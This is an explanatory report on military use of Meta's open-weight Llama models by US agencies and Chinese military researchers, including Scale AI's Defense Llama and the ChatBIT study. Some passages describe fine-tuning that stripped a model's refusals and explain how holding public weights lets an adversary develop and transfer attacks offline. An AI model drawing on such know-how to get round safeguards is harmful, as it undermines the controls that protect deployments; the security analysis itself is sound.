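# Using open-weight AI models in government and defense when adversaries hold the same weights

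## Open weights and the 2024 opening of Llama to US national security work

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta began releasing for download in 2023. On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that US defense and intelligence agencies and their contractors could build on it. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers with ties to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an older Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Each side could therefore start from a model that the other also held. An opponent can analyze the original offline for as long as it likes and test attacks on it before using them against the deployed version.

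### Weights, fine-tuning and access

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Meta first released Llama 3 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on their own machines, observe its internal signals and alter it.

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the model's weights, usually under a licence with conditions. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, counts Llama as open-weight and contrasts it with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, whose developers keep the weights private and let customers send in questions. Meta prefers the term "open source". Meyer (2024) explains in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that many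 programmers object to that term because Meta does not disclose its training data and restricts what people may do with the model. One of the restrictions concerned military use.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen body of data. Scale AI, a data company and defense contractor, did this when it trained Llama 3 on military doctrine. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. For example, a square matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million weights. Instead of changing W, LoRA might train two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of what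 W holds. An agency could thus keep a single copy of Llama and attach one small file for logistics work and another for intelligence reports, though an adversary could still download the same W.

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the target model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can observe the model's internal signals, as a foreign laboratory can once it has downloaded Llama 3. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. An attacker with no-box access cannot even query the model, as when a foreign intelligence service cannot enter the classified network where the model runs. If that model is a fine-tuned Llama, the adversary has white-box access to the public model and no-box access to the version in service. The danger depends on how much of what the adversary learns from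 the public model also applies to the fine-tuned version.

### What Meta announced

Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced in the blog post *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to private companies supporting them. He named 14 partners. Six sell cloud services or software (Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake), five are defense or government technology contractors (Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI), and three are consultancies (Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte).

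Clegg described what some of the companies were doing with Llama. Oracle was building a tool that condenses aircraft maintenance documents to help technicians diagnose faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama to help national security teams with tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin had added Llama to its AI Factory, an internal development platform, for code generation, data analysis and business processes. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting the models on secure clouds for sensitive data, and IBM was bringing Llama to national security agencies that run their own data centers.

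All this is one company's description of its partners' work, much of which was still under way at the time. Clegg named no military unit, date or result for any of it. He was more tentative about logistics, cyber defense and tracking terrorist financing, saying that large language models can help with them but not that anyone was using Llama for them.

The US government was already using Llama before November 2024. In a March submission to the US Commerce Department, Meta (2024) said that departments and agencies across the government were building tools on Llama 2 to improve efficiency and services. AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud business, had offered Llama 3 in a region of its government cloud since 1 August. In November, Meta allowed military and intelligence uses, which its own terms had prohibited.

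Meyer doubts that Meta was responding to the Reuters report, despite the close dates, because nobody assembles that many partnerships in a couple of days. He does think Meta was partly motivated by fear of the kind of reaction the report drew. Members of Congress were using the ChatBIT story to argue for export controls on American models. Much of Clegg's post argues against that policy. He wrote that a global open standard for AI will emerge whether or not the United States takes part, so American models should be the ones the world builds on.

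### An exception to Meta's own terms

Everyone who downloads Llama accepts a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to use the model, or let others use it, for activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The first example it lists is "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", together with anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for defense goods and services. Weapon development is listed separately. The military clause also appears in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

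As written, these terms barred both the US Army and the People's Liberation Army from using Llama to plan military operations. Meta told Reuters that the Chinese researchers had broken its terms, according to GZERO Media. However, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reports that Meta gave US defense agencies and contractors "approval" for the new uses, and Deccan Herald called the step an exception to the acceptable use policy.

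Meta did not write the exception into the policy. Clegg did not mention the policy or any departure from it, and the Llama 3 text on Meta's developer site still contains no exception for any government. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, however, an agency, a government partner or a researcher whose intended use the terms prohibit can send Meta a detailed request, which Meta considers case by case. The exception therefore seems to consist of private permissions, with the public prohibition still in place. The website does not give the scope of these permissions, so a contractor would do well to have Meta's answer in writing, with the uses and model versions specified.

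The prohibition had controlled little. Meta explains in the same FAQ that once someone has downloaded Llama, the company cannot see the model's inputs or outputs unless the user shares them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced such policies. A contractor with federal customers still has good reason to respect a licence, because it could lose contracts over a breach, but a foreign military has much less reason to do so. The clause therefore mostly restrained organisations that were inclined to comply. Lifting it for Americans changed what they could do openly, but it did not change anyone's ability to download the weights.

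### Permission is not accreditation

Meta's "approval" was a licensor's permission to use Llama, not a security certification. A government must decide for itself whether a system is secure enough to hold sensitive data. For cloud services, US officials make that decision through FedRAMP, the federal authorization program, and the Defense Department's numbered Impact Levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data.

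Llama went through this process about half a year later, and only as part of a hosted service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) announced in May 2025 that agencies could use Llama 3 8B and 70B at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 within the government regions of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. FedScoop, a trade publication on federal technology, reported the authorizations based on a post by an Amazon director, and described the data involved as some of the government's most sensitive civilian and military information. Levels 4 and 5 do not cover classified data. The authorization applies only to Llama as Amazon runs it, so an agency that downloads the same weights onto its own server has to seek a separate authorization.

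In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the federal government, announced an arrangement with Meta for government-wide use of Llama. GSA (2025) says that agencies no longer need to negotiate individually and that it verified that Llama "meets federal requirements", but it does not list those requirements. Since Meta gives the models away, GSA had no price to negotiate, and its work was mostly this paperwork. An official deciding whether a Llama system may handle particular data would still need the security authorization for that system.

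### Defense Llama

Defense Llama, which Scale AI unveiled on the day of Clegg's post, is the military use with the most detailed public record. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes it as a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for American national security missions through a collaboration among Scale AI, Meta and defense experts. Meyer points out that Meta was also an investor in Scale AI. The announcement gives the model's family but not its size, and does not specify whether the engineers retrained all the weights or used a method like LoRA.

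Scale AI built Defense Llama because the public model kept declining to answer. Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, explained the problem in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*. Developers train commercial models to avoid discussing warfare, which makes sense for the general public but hinders an officer on a classified network who asks about war planning, even in an exercise, and is told to seek a diplomatic solution. Another complaint was that answers written in the style of social media inspired little confidence.

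The company addressed both in training. It assembled a dataset of military doctrine, international humanitarian law and policies meant to match the Defense Department's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. Its engineers then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. For the tone, they used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people review a response and supply the kind they would have preferred, and training moves the model towards it. Many of these preferred responses drew on the intelligence community's existing style guides.

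Meta's Llama 4 policy forbids users to circumvent or remove safety measures, a clause the Llama 3 policy lacks. A contractor who repeated Scale AI's exercise on Llama 4 would therefore seem to need Meta's consent both for the military purpose and for loosening the model's refusals.

Scale AI says the model is meant for planning military or intelligence operations and understanding adversaries' vulnerabilities. It gives the example of a planner who wants to know how an enemy would attack a US base, in order to prepare against it. In a demonstration for DefenseScoop's reporter, Tadross asked Defense Llama and a commercial model which munition suits a hardened target near a civilian building and what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. Defense Llama answered both questions at length, while the commercial model declined to answer either. The demonstration showed that the fine-tuning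 had removed refusals on those two questions. It is poor evidence that the answers were sound, because the company was testing its own product and only Tadross assessed accuracy, saying that the Iran answer matched what Iran had actually done.

People were already using the model when Scale AI announced it. Tadross said that users from combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or function, and from other military groups had access on certain networks, and DefenseScoop reported both experimental and operational use on classified ones. He would not say which networks or units. Scale AI had worked on the model with Meta for about a year, so the exception of 4 November made public work that was already under way. The evidence for integration with command and control platforms, intelligence tools and decision-support systems is weaker, because Scale AI said only that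 the model was "available" for it. The company offers Defense Llama solely inside Donovan, its platform for government customers, in controlled government environments. No government official confirms any of this in either account, so the evidence of classified use comes from the vendor and from a reporter who saw the product but not its users.

### Allies and later uses

From the start, Meta's permission also covered similar agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States. A Meta spokesperson confirmed this in November 2024, NDTV reported. The list did not include Israel. Meta told Mobile World Live that it would consider US government requests to add other countries.

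In September 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union, as Galvin (2025) also reported for Euronews. Kaplan, Clegg's successor at Meta, wrote of expanding "access", but developers in these countries could already download Llama models, and their defense ministries gained permission to use them. Another restriction may still apply to European contractors. According to Meta's FAQ, the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 limit the rights of companies based in the EU to use multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. Kaplan does not mention this limit, so a contractor in Paris or Berlin would have to ask Meta about it.

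That same month Meta published a list of uses under the title *How Meta Is Supporting US National Security With AI*. The most prominent is SOFChat, which the start-up Legion Intelligence launched with US Special Operations Command as the command's first organisation-wide generative AI platform. Meta claims that special operations forces using SOFChat write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video footage nine times faster. Meta gives no baseline, method or government source for these figures, and does not separate Llama's contribution from that of the rest of the platform.

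The other entries vary in how specific they are. Engineers at Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, the company's advanced projects division, used Llama to build a virtual expert on the government's Joint Simulation Environment, a flight simulation system, and wrote compatible code with its help. This work is finished and tied to a named government program, though the users were a contractor's engineers, not soldiers. EdgeRunner AI has a Llama-based model that can run offline on an ordinary laptop, for jobs such as translating, finding a safe place to land an aircraft or working out food and water needs. Meta says that Llama is "supporting military missions" in this way but names no unit. Kaplan adds a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command to test whether AI combined with augmented and virtual reality can speed up routine repairs, but he reports no result. Meta names a military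 organisation that could confirm or deny the account for both SOFChat and the Army project, which makes them better documented than anything Clegg listed in 2024 except Scale AI's work, though the public source for all these entries is still Meta.

### Llama after Muse

Meta has since turned to a new family of models called Muse. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight line for laptops (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*). It also plans to release open weights for Muse Spark 1.2, whose outputs helped train Glimmer, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta has also changed the licence. Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of forbidden uses (Hugging Face, 2026, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*). Unless Meta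 attaches a separate policy, neither American nor Chinese military users need an exception to use Muse Glimmer.

Meta's developer site still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models, and an undated product page, Scale AI's *Donovan*, still advertises Defense Llama as a ready-made option. Hosting companies are retiring some versions. AWS set 7 July 2026 as the end date for Llama 3.2 3B and 90B in its commercial regions, and it blocks new fine-tuning jobs on any model it has marked for retirement. An agency with its own copy of the weights can keep using a retired version, which is one practical advantage of open-weight models for systems that stay in service for years. Agencies can also choose other American open-weight models. In June, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the same FedRAMP and Impact Level approvals for open-weight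 models from OpenAI and Nvidia.

It is harder to establish whether American forces still use Llama, because a product page shows only that a product is for sale. Meta is not among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements for classified networks, which are listed in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's general AI portal added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini in August. Llama could still be in use, since Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are among the eight and were all on Clegg's list of Llama partners, and a system fielded in 2024 or 2025 may well still be running. But the most recent uses that Meta has tied to a named military command date from September 2025, so planners should treat Llama's present role in US forces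 as unconfirmed.

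## Establishing what Chinese military researchers did with Llama

Reuters based its account of ChatBIT mainly on a seven-page article in a Chinese defense journal. Several details changed as journalists and analysts repeated the story, and some of the changes made the model sound newer and more capable than the evidence supports. Anyone judging such a report has to go back to the original publication and find out who wrote it, which model they started from, what they measured and whether anyone has put the result to use.

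### The article behind ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to build a model for open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from publicly available material such as news reports and websites. Three of the six researchers (Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and Li Yugang) list the Beijing Institute of Technology as their affiliation, and its initials presumably explain the model's name. Wei Shunping is at Minzu University of China. Geng Guotong is at the Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei is at the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, both part of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

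The military connection is therefore well established. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, also publishes the journal. But the only grant the team acknowledges came from Beijing's municipal science foundation, and they published openly, which looks more like academic research than a weapons program.

Zhang and colleagues explain that general-purpose language models invent facts too often for direct use in military intelligence. To reduce the problem, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight model they call LLaMA-13B. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites their article when discussing LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on to the original weights. The team may therefore have used this method.

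The Chinese abstract describes a dataset on military subjects gathered from the internet. Reuters called it "military dialogue records", which can suggest recorded conversations between soldiers. Cheung writes that Chinese researchers also build training data from classified documents and feedback from military personnel, but his footnote cites an article about large models in policing. The claim may be true, but it needs better support before anyone relies on it.

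### What the BLEU and ROUGE scores measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American researchers had made from LLaMA the year before. They scored the models with BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

IBM researchers designed BLEU for machine translation. It starts from the model's answer and takes the share of its single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. With p₁ to p₄ for those four shares, the usual formula is

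BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE, which comes from research on automatic summaries, starts from the reference instead. ROUGE-1 is the share of its single words that the answer contains, and ROUGE-2 is the share of its word pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. Many programs combine these shares with the matching shares of the answer.

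Suppose the reference answer is "The laboratory develops armour for tanks" and a model produces "The laboratory develops armour for ships". Five of the six words match, as do four of the five pairs of consecutive words, three of the four triples and two of the three sequences of four. On a scale of 0 to 100, this false answer gets a BLEU score of 76 and a ROUGE-1 score of 83. Another model's answer, "Its engineers make protective plating for armoured vehicles", is roughly right but shares only the word "for" with the reference, so it gets a BLEU score of 0 and a ROUGE-1 score of 17.

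ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. The scale must be 0 to 100, since no margin could exceed 1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The margins show that ChatBIT's wording was slightly closer to the reference answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but these scores cannot establish that.

The comparison also favoured ChatBIT because, unlike Vicuna, it had been trained on military questions. If the reference answers came from the same collection as the training records, ChatBIT could have gained two or three points just by picking up their style. BLEU and ROUGE are general formulas, although Cheung calls them "military-relevant benchmarks", so any military content would have to come from the test questions.

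Cheung describes two of the example answers in the article. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna-13B got the answer wrong. Asked how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis, while Vicuna-13B's was superficial. The examples are easier to interpret than the scores, but the researchers chose them, and a web search would answer the question about the laboratory.

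The researchers named four scores for ChatBIT, but none measured whether its answers were true. That omission matters most here because the team built ChatBIT to reduce invented facts. The gap is still narrower than Reuters suggested when it noted, in a report that ran in the Taipei Times, that the researchers did not elaborate on how they defined performance.

The researchers did not specify whether ChatBIT had been put into service, according to Reuters. They wrote that uses in strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making "will be explored", so these uses were still only planned. Later accounts are less precise. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, presents ChatBIT as a model designed to support military operations, including battlefield intelligence and operational decisions.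 No public evidence shows that ChatBIT has gone beyond a research prototype.

### The "90 percent of GPT-4" claim

Reuters also wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as "ChatGPT-4". Cheung applies the figure to Vicuna-13B, which he says "allegedly" reached roughly 90 percent of GPT-4's performance. Neither account describes a test of ChatBIT against GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model when Vicuna came out.

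The figure goes back to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post in which students and advisers from five universities released the model. They used GPT-4 as the judge and claimed that Vicuna had more than 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. People probably confused GPT-4 with ChatGPT because the post's subtitle, "Impressing GPT-4 with 90%* ChatGPT Quality", contains both names.

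The Vicuna team used GPT-4 to generate questions in eight categories, including estimation puzzles, role play, coding and mathematics, and selected ten from each. GPT-4 then compared two models' answers to each question and scored each out of 10. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna received 638 points and ChatGPT 693, so Vicuna's total was 92 percent of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer higher on 55 percent of the questions.

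LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It also warned that GPT-4 was poor at judging coding and mathematics answers and that Vicuna might get facts wrong. A commander who was told that the PLA had beaten a model nearly as good as GPT-4 would badly overestimate ChatBIT. On the published evidence, ChatBIT did slightly better in its own specialty than another inexpensive adaptation of LLaMA.

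### Which Llama, and which licence

Reuters reported that the researchers used Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in July 2023, and RSIS repeated this a year after the Reuters report. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and the English abstract. Cheung says the model is based on Llama 2, but the details he gives are those of the first LLaMA, which Meta described in a February 2023 paper and trained on one trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). LMSYS also gives one trillion for the first LLaMA, while Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion.

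Chinese authors also use the old capital letters for Llama 2, so spelling alone does not identify the model, but they tend to keep the number. Liu, for example, writes "LLaMA-2" for the second generation in *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向*, a Chinese review of key technologies for large models. ChatBIT's base was therefore almost certainly the first LLaMA. The naming in the abstract may be careless, but the only other evidence for Llama 2 is Reuters's wording and the accounts that agree with it.

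The legal position depends on the version of Llama. Meta's complaint to Reuters about ChatBIT rested on its acceptable use policy, which it introduced alongside Llama 2. Meta released the first LLaMA under an earlier licence for non-commercial research, so whether Zhang and colleagues broke Meta's terms depends on the wording of that licence.

It is also unclear how the team obtained the weights. At first Meta gave them only to researchers whose applications it approved, but within about a week someone posted a copy online and it spread widely. Neither Reuters nor Cheung reports whether the Beijing Institute of Technology applied successfully or the team used a leaked copy. If the team used a leaked copy, it would never have accepted Meta's terms, and Meta would have no agreement to enforce.

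Engineers at two Chinese state defense companies committed a clearer breach, since they named Llama 2 as their model and the policy applies to it. Reuters reported no action by Meta against them or against ChatBIT's makers. Cheung calls the restrictions "paper tigers", which is fair with regard to the PLA. He recommends stronger oversight of open models, but once a model is published, an overseer would see no more of its use than Meta does.

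### Jamming, simulated forces and policing

The engineers work for the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds military aircraft, and the China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), which makes weapons for ground forces. Cheung summarises both papers.

Researchers at AVIC simulated an aircraft defending itself by jamming enemy radar. They combined Llama 2 with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. Llama 2 set the general jamming settings, and the reinforcement learning agents made quick tactical changes as the simulated opponent manoeuvred. Reward scores were about 25 to 31 percent higher with Llama 2.

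The result is more relevant to combat than anything in the ChatBIT article, because the researchers tested the model on a military task. However, the reward is a score that its designers define. If they add points for an effective jamming choice and subtract some for a wasted one, a 30 percent higher score does not mean that 30 percent more aircraft survive. How well the score predicts performance in combat also depends on how closely the simulated radar and opponent match real ones. The paper is good evidence that AVIC's engineers ran Llama 2 in an electronic warfare experiment, but it provides no evidence that an aircraft carries the model.

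NORINCO's researchers wanted to use Llama 2 in computer-generated forces, the simulated troops and vehicles used in training exercises. They proposed having the model make plans from information about terrain and enemy movements and write varied scripts for the simulated units to follow. Cheung describes a diagram of a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter version but reports no measured results, and characterizes the work as exploration.

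The policing papers, which concern China's domestic security services, discuss using Llama to extract facts from police reports, summarise incidents and sort events by type, so that officers can spend more time on emergencies. Cheung names Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, as a place where the techniques were being studied. The papers suggest that Llama had attracted interest across Chinese state security, but they add no evidence about the PLA.

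### What the dispute over ChatBIT was about

Cheung reasonably described the papers to Reuters as the first substantial evidence of PLA experts "systematically researching and trying to leverage" open-source language models, especially Meta's. But a small gain in word overlap, a better reward in a simulation and a proposal for training software do not support the conclusion in his written analysis that adapted Llama models "are improving the country's national defense capabilities".

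A dataset the size of ChatBIT's can greatly change how a model answers, though it adds much less to the model's underlying ability. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT had achieved much and called its 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that go into most models. She was probably right about underlying ability, but developers use those trillions for the original training, and fine-tuning needs far less. The Vicuna team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations in one day on eight processors, for around $300. When GPT-4 graded both models' answers to the same 80 questions, the fine-tuned version scored 694 points and the original scored 513.

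A Meta spokesperson argued instead that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated" version of Llama was irrelevant, given China's investment of more than a trillion dollars in AI. That description fits ChatBIT's base model, which was more than a year old when the article appeared, but it leaves out AVIC and NORINCO, which used the next generation. Meta was also about to argue that Llama would help American national security agencies, which is hard to reconcile with calling the same family of models irrelevant to China's military.

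William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thought that nobody could keep China "out of the cookie jar". He pointed to how much the best Chinese and American AI scientists collaborate, and his center had counted 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. His argument implies that withholding Llama would have delayed Chinese military researchers only a little. Within a few months those researchers had strong Chinese models to use instead, which supports his argument.

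### From Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

Better evidence has come out since 2024, mostly from patents and purchase notices. Haver's *Artificial Eyes* (2025), a study for the threat intelligence company Recorded Future, examined Chinese military writing, patent applications and procurement records. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* drew on thousands of PLA procurement documents that they and colleagues at CSET had analyzed. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports on an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The table lists some of the documents these sources describe, with one of Cheung's papers for comparison.

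| Date | Organisation | Document | Models named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Institute under NORINCO | Conference paper on simulated forces | Llama 2 | Cheung |
| October 2024 | NORINCO's ordnance research academy | Patent application for a military intelligence model | ChatGLM | Haver |
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Patent application on satellite imagery | Llama 2, Code Llama | Haver |
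| December 2024 | Academy of Military Science | Patent application on news briefs | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan | Haver |
| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | Request for 16 Nvidia H100 chips | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | PLA unit | Request for a translation and analysis system | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Chinese military | Request for command system servers | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |

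ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan and DeepSeek are Chinese model families, and BLOOM came from an international research project. The lead inventor on the December 2024 application was Geng Guotong, who also co-wrote the ChatBIT article. Half a year after that article, he again proposed fine-tuning a general model for open-source intelligence, this time to write Chinese briefs from English websites, with Llama now one of several options.

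DeepSeek became the usual choice after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in military and defense industry procurement records by late May, far more than to ChatGLM or Qwen, though some were repeat references to the same document. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of separate documents over six months of 2025. Reuters, in a report in The Jerusalem Post, said it saw a dozen PLA tenders that pointed to DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The counts differ because each group searched different records by different methods, but DeepSeek is well ahead in all of them.

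They do not measure how much the PLA uses AI. The procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, and many of the PLA's purchases never become public. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers thousands of PLA requests, but only from 2023 and 2024, so it cannot show what the PLA asked for after R1.

A purchase notice is evidence that a unit wanted to buy something. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from Anhui province for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defense, that had to work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". According to IANS, the House committees cite a notice of 10 July for a cyber range with DeepSeek and the same two functions. The two notices may be stages of one project, so counting them separately could exaggerate demand. The committees did not identify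 any live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

Some evidence goes beyond requests. TRS, a Chinese software company, says it has supplied defense customers, including two PLA universities, with an open-source intelligence model built on DeepSeek. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang design institute said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. NORINCO has unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can drive itself on support missions at 50 kilometers per hour. All three statements come from the seller or the user, as do Scale AI's statements about Defense Llama. Haver warns that companies in this market have reason to exaggerate, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found in the documents exist.

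A model's name in a tender does not always reveal its origin. The R1 release included a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Llama 3.3, and the laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025 may well have meant that one. If so, a PLA laboratory was planning to use an American model under a Chinese name. Llama's absence from tenders is also weak evidence that the PLA has stopped using it, because a laboratory can download the weights for free without announcing it.

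ChatBIT's basic method has stayed in use longer than its base model. *一种面向特定信息领域的大模型命名实体识别方法* (Li, Liu and Zheng, 2026) presents a way to extract names of people, places and organisations from open-source material. Two of the three researchers work for a unit of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The team fine-tuned a small general-purpose model and connected it to a store of expert knowledge, and they stress how little this cost.

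Chinese military researchers also learn from American models whose weights they do not have. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In one paper, members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks. Keeping weights private therefore does not fully protect a model's capabilities, although distillation transfers only some of them and requires access to the original model.

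### Chinese concerns about foreign and open models

Chinese researchers had practical reasons to look beyond Llama. Cheung reports that they complained it was trained on too little Chinese text and had too little military knowledge. They also had a long-standing political reason. In 2023, before DeepSeek became well known, Liu named developing base models that China itself controls as one of two core tasks for the country's basic research on large models. PLA writers discussing DeepSeek have since used the phrase "algorithmic sovereignty", which the Jamestown Foundation links to the wish to depend less on Western suppliers.

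The members of Unit 96941 considered third-party models unsuitable for classified information. Haver cites researchers at a Chinese police university who warned in 2024 that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work because it is an American product trained largely on English text. Running a downloaded copy of Llama would keep an analyst's questions inside China, but it raises the same concern about values because Llama was also trained mostly on English text.

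No Chinese author quoted in these studies argues that the United States could attack a Chinese system by examining the Llama weights inside it. The closest warning concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese model. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some analysts of the PLA's plans for DeepSeek fear that its open parts could expose code, leak data or help an adversary manipulate the system. In response, supporters of wide deployment propose watermarks, stricter logins and checks on the models.

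Chinese models carry that risk too. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. American companies already use some of the model families that appear in PLA tenders, according to IANS. Moving from Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen has reduced Chinese military users' dependence on an American developer, but their opponents can still download the same weights.

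## Working out what an adversary gains from holding the same weights

An adversary that downloads Llama can use it for its own work, as the makers of ChatBIT did. It can also study the model to attack someone else's system built on it. The dispute over ChatBIT was almost entirely about the first use, while an official responsible for an American deployment mainly needs to know about the second. Many arguments about one of these uses have little to do with the other.

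### Using the model and attacking a deployment

How much an adversary gains from using the model directly depends on how capable the model is and what else is available. The developer's safeguards hardly limit this use, because anyone who holds a copy can train the refusals out of it, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out.

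A model is useful for planning an attack on a deployment much more because it resembles the target than because it is capable. If an American agency still runs an outdated Llama, an attacker wants that version. Meta's dismissal of ChatBIT's base model as outdated is therefore a fair comment on its value as a military assistant, but it doesn't address this use. Nor do China's own strong models replace access to Llama for this purpose. DeepSeek can write a PLA analyst's briefs, but it is a poorer guide to how a Llama-based system will behave. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that attacks on a fine-tuned model succeeded more often when they were developed on the public model it was built from than on unrelated models.

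Export controls would do little against such attacks, because a ban on publishing the next American model would not recall the weights that current deployments are built on.

### What possession adds

The first thing an adversary gains from holding the weights is unlimited trials that nobody else can see. A company that hosts a model can log suspicious queries and close the account that sent them. Suppose one candidate attack in a thousand works. Someone who gets 20 attempts before losing access has a 2 percent chance of finding one that works, while someone who can make 5,000 attempts has a 99 percent chance. Kuo and colleagues add that people who hold the weights can combine and adapt attacks in ways that users of a hosted model cannot.

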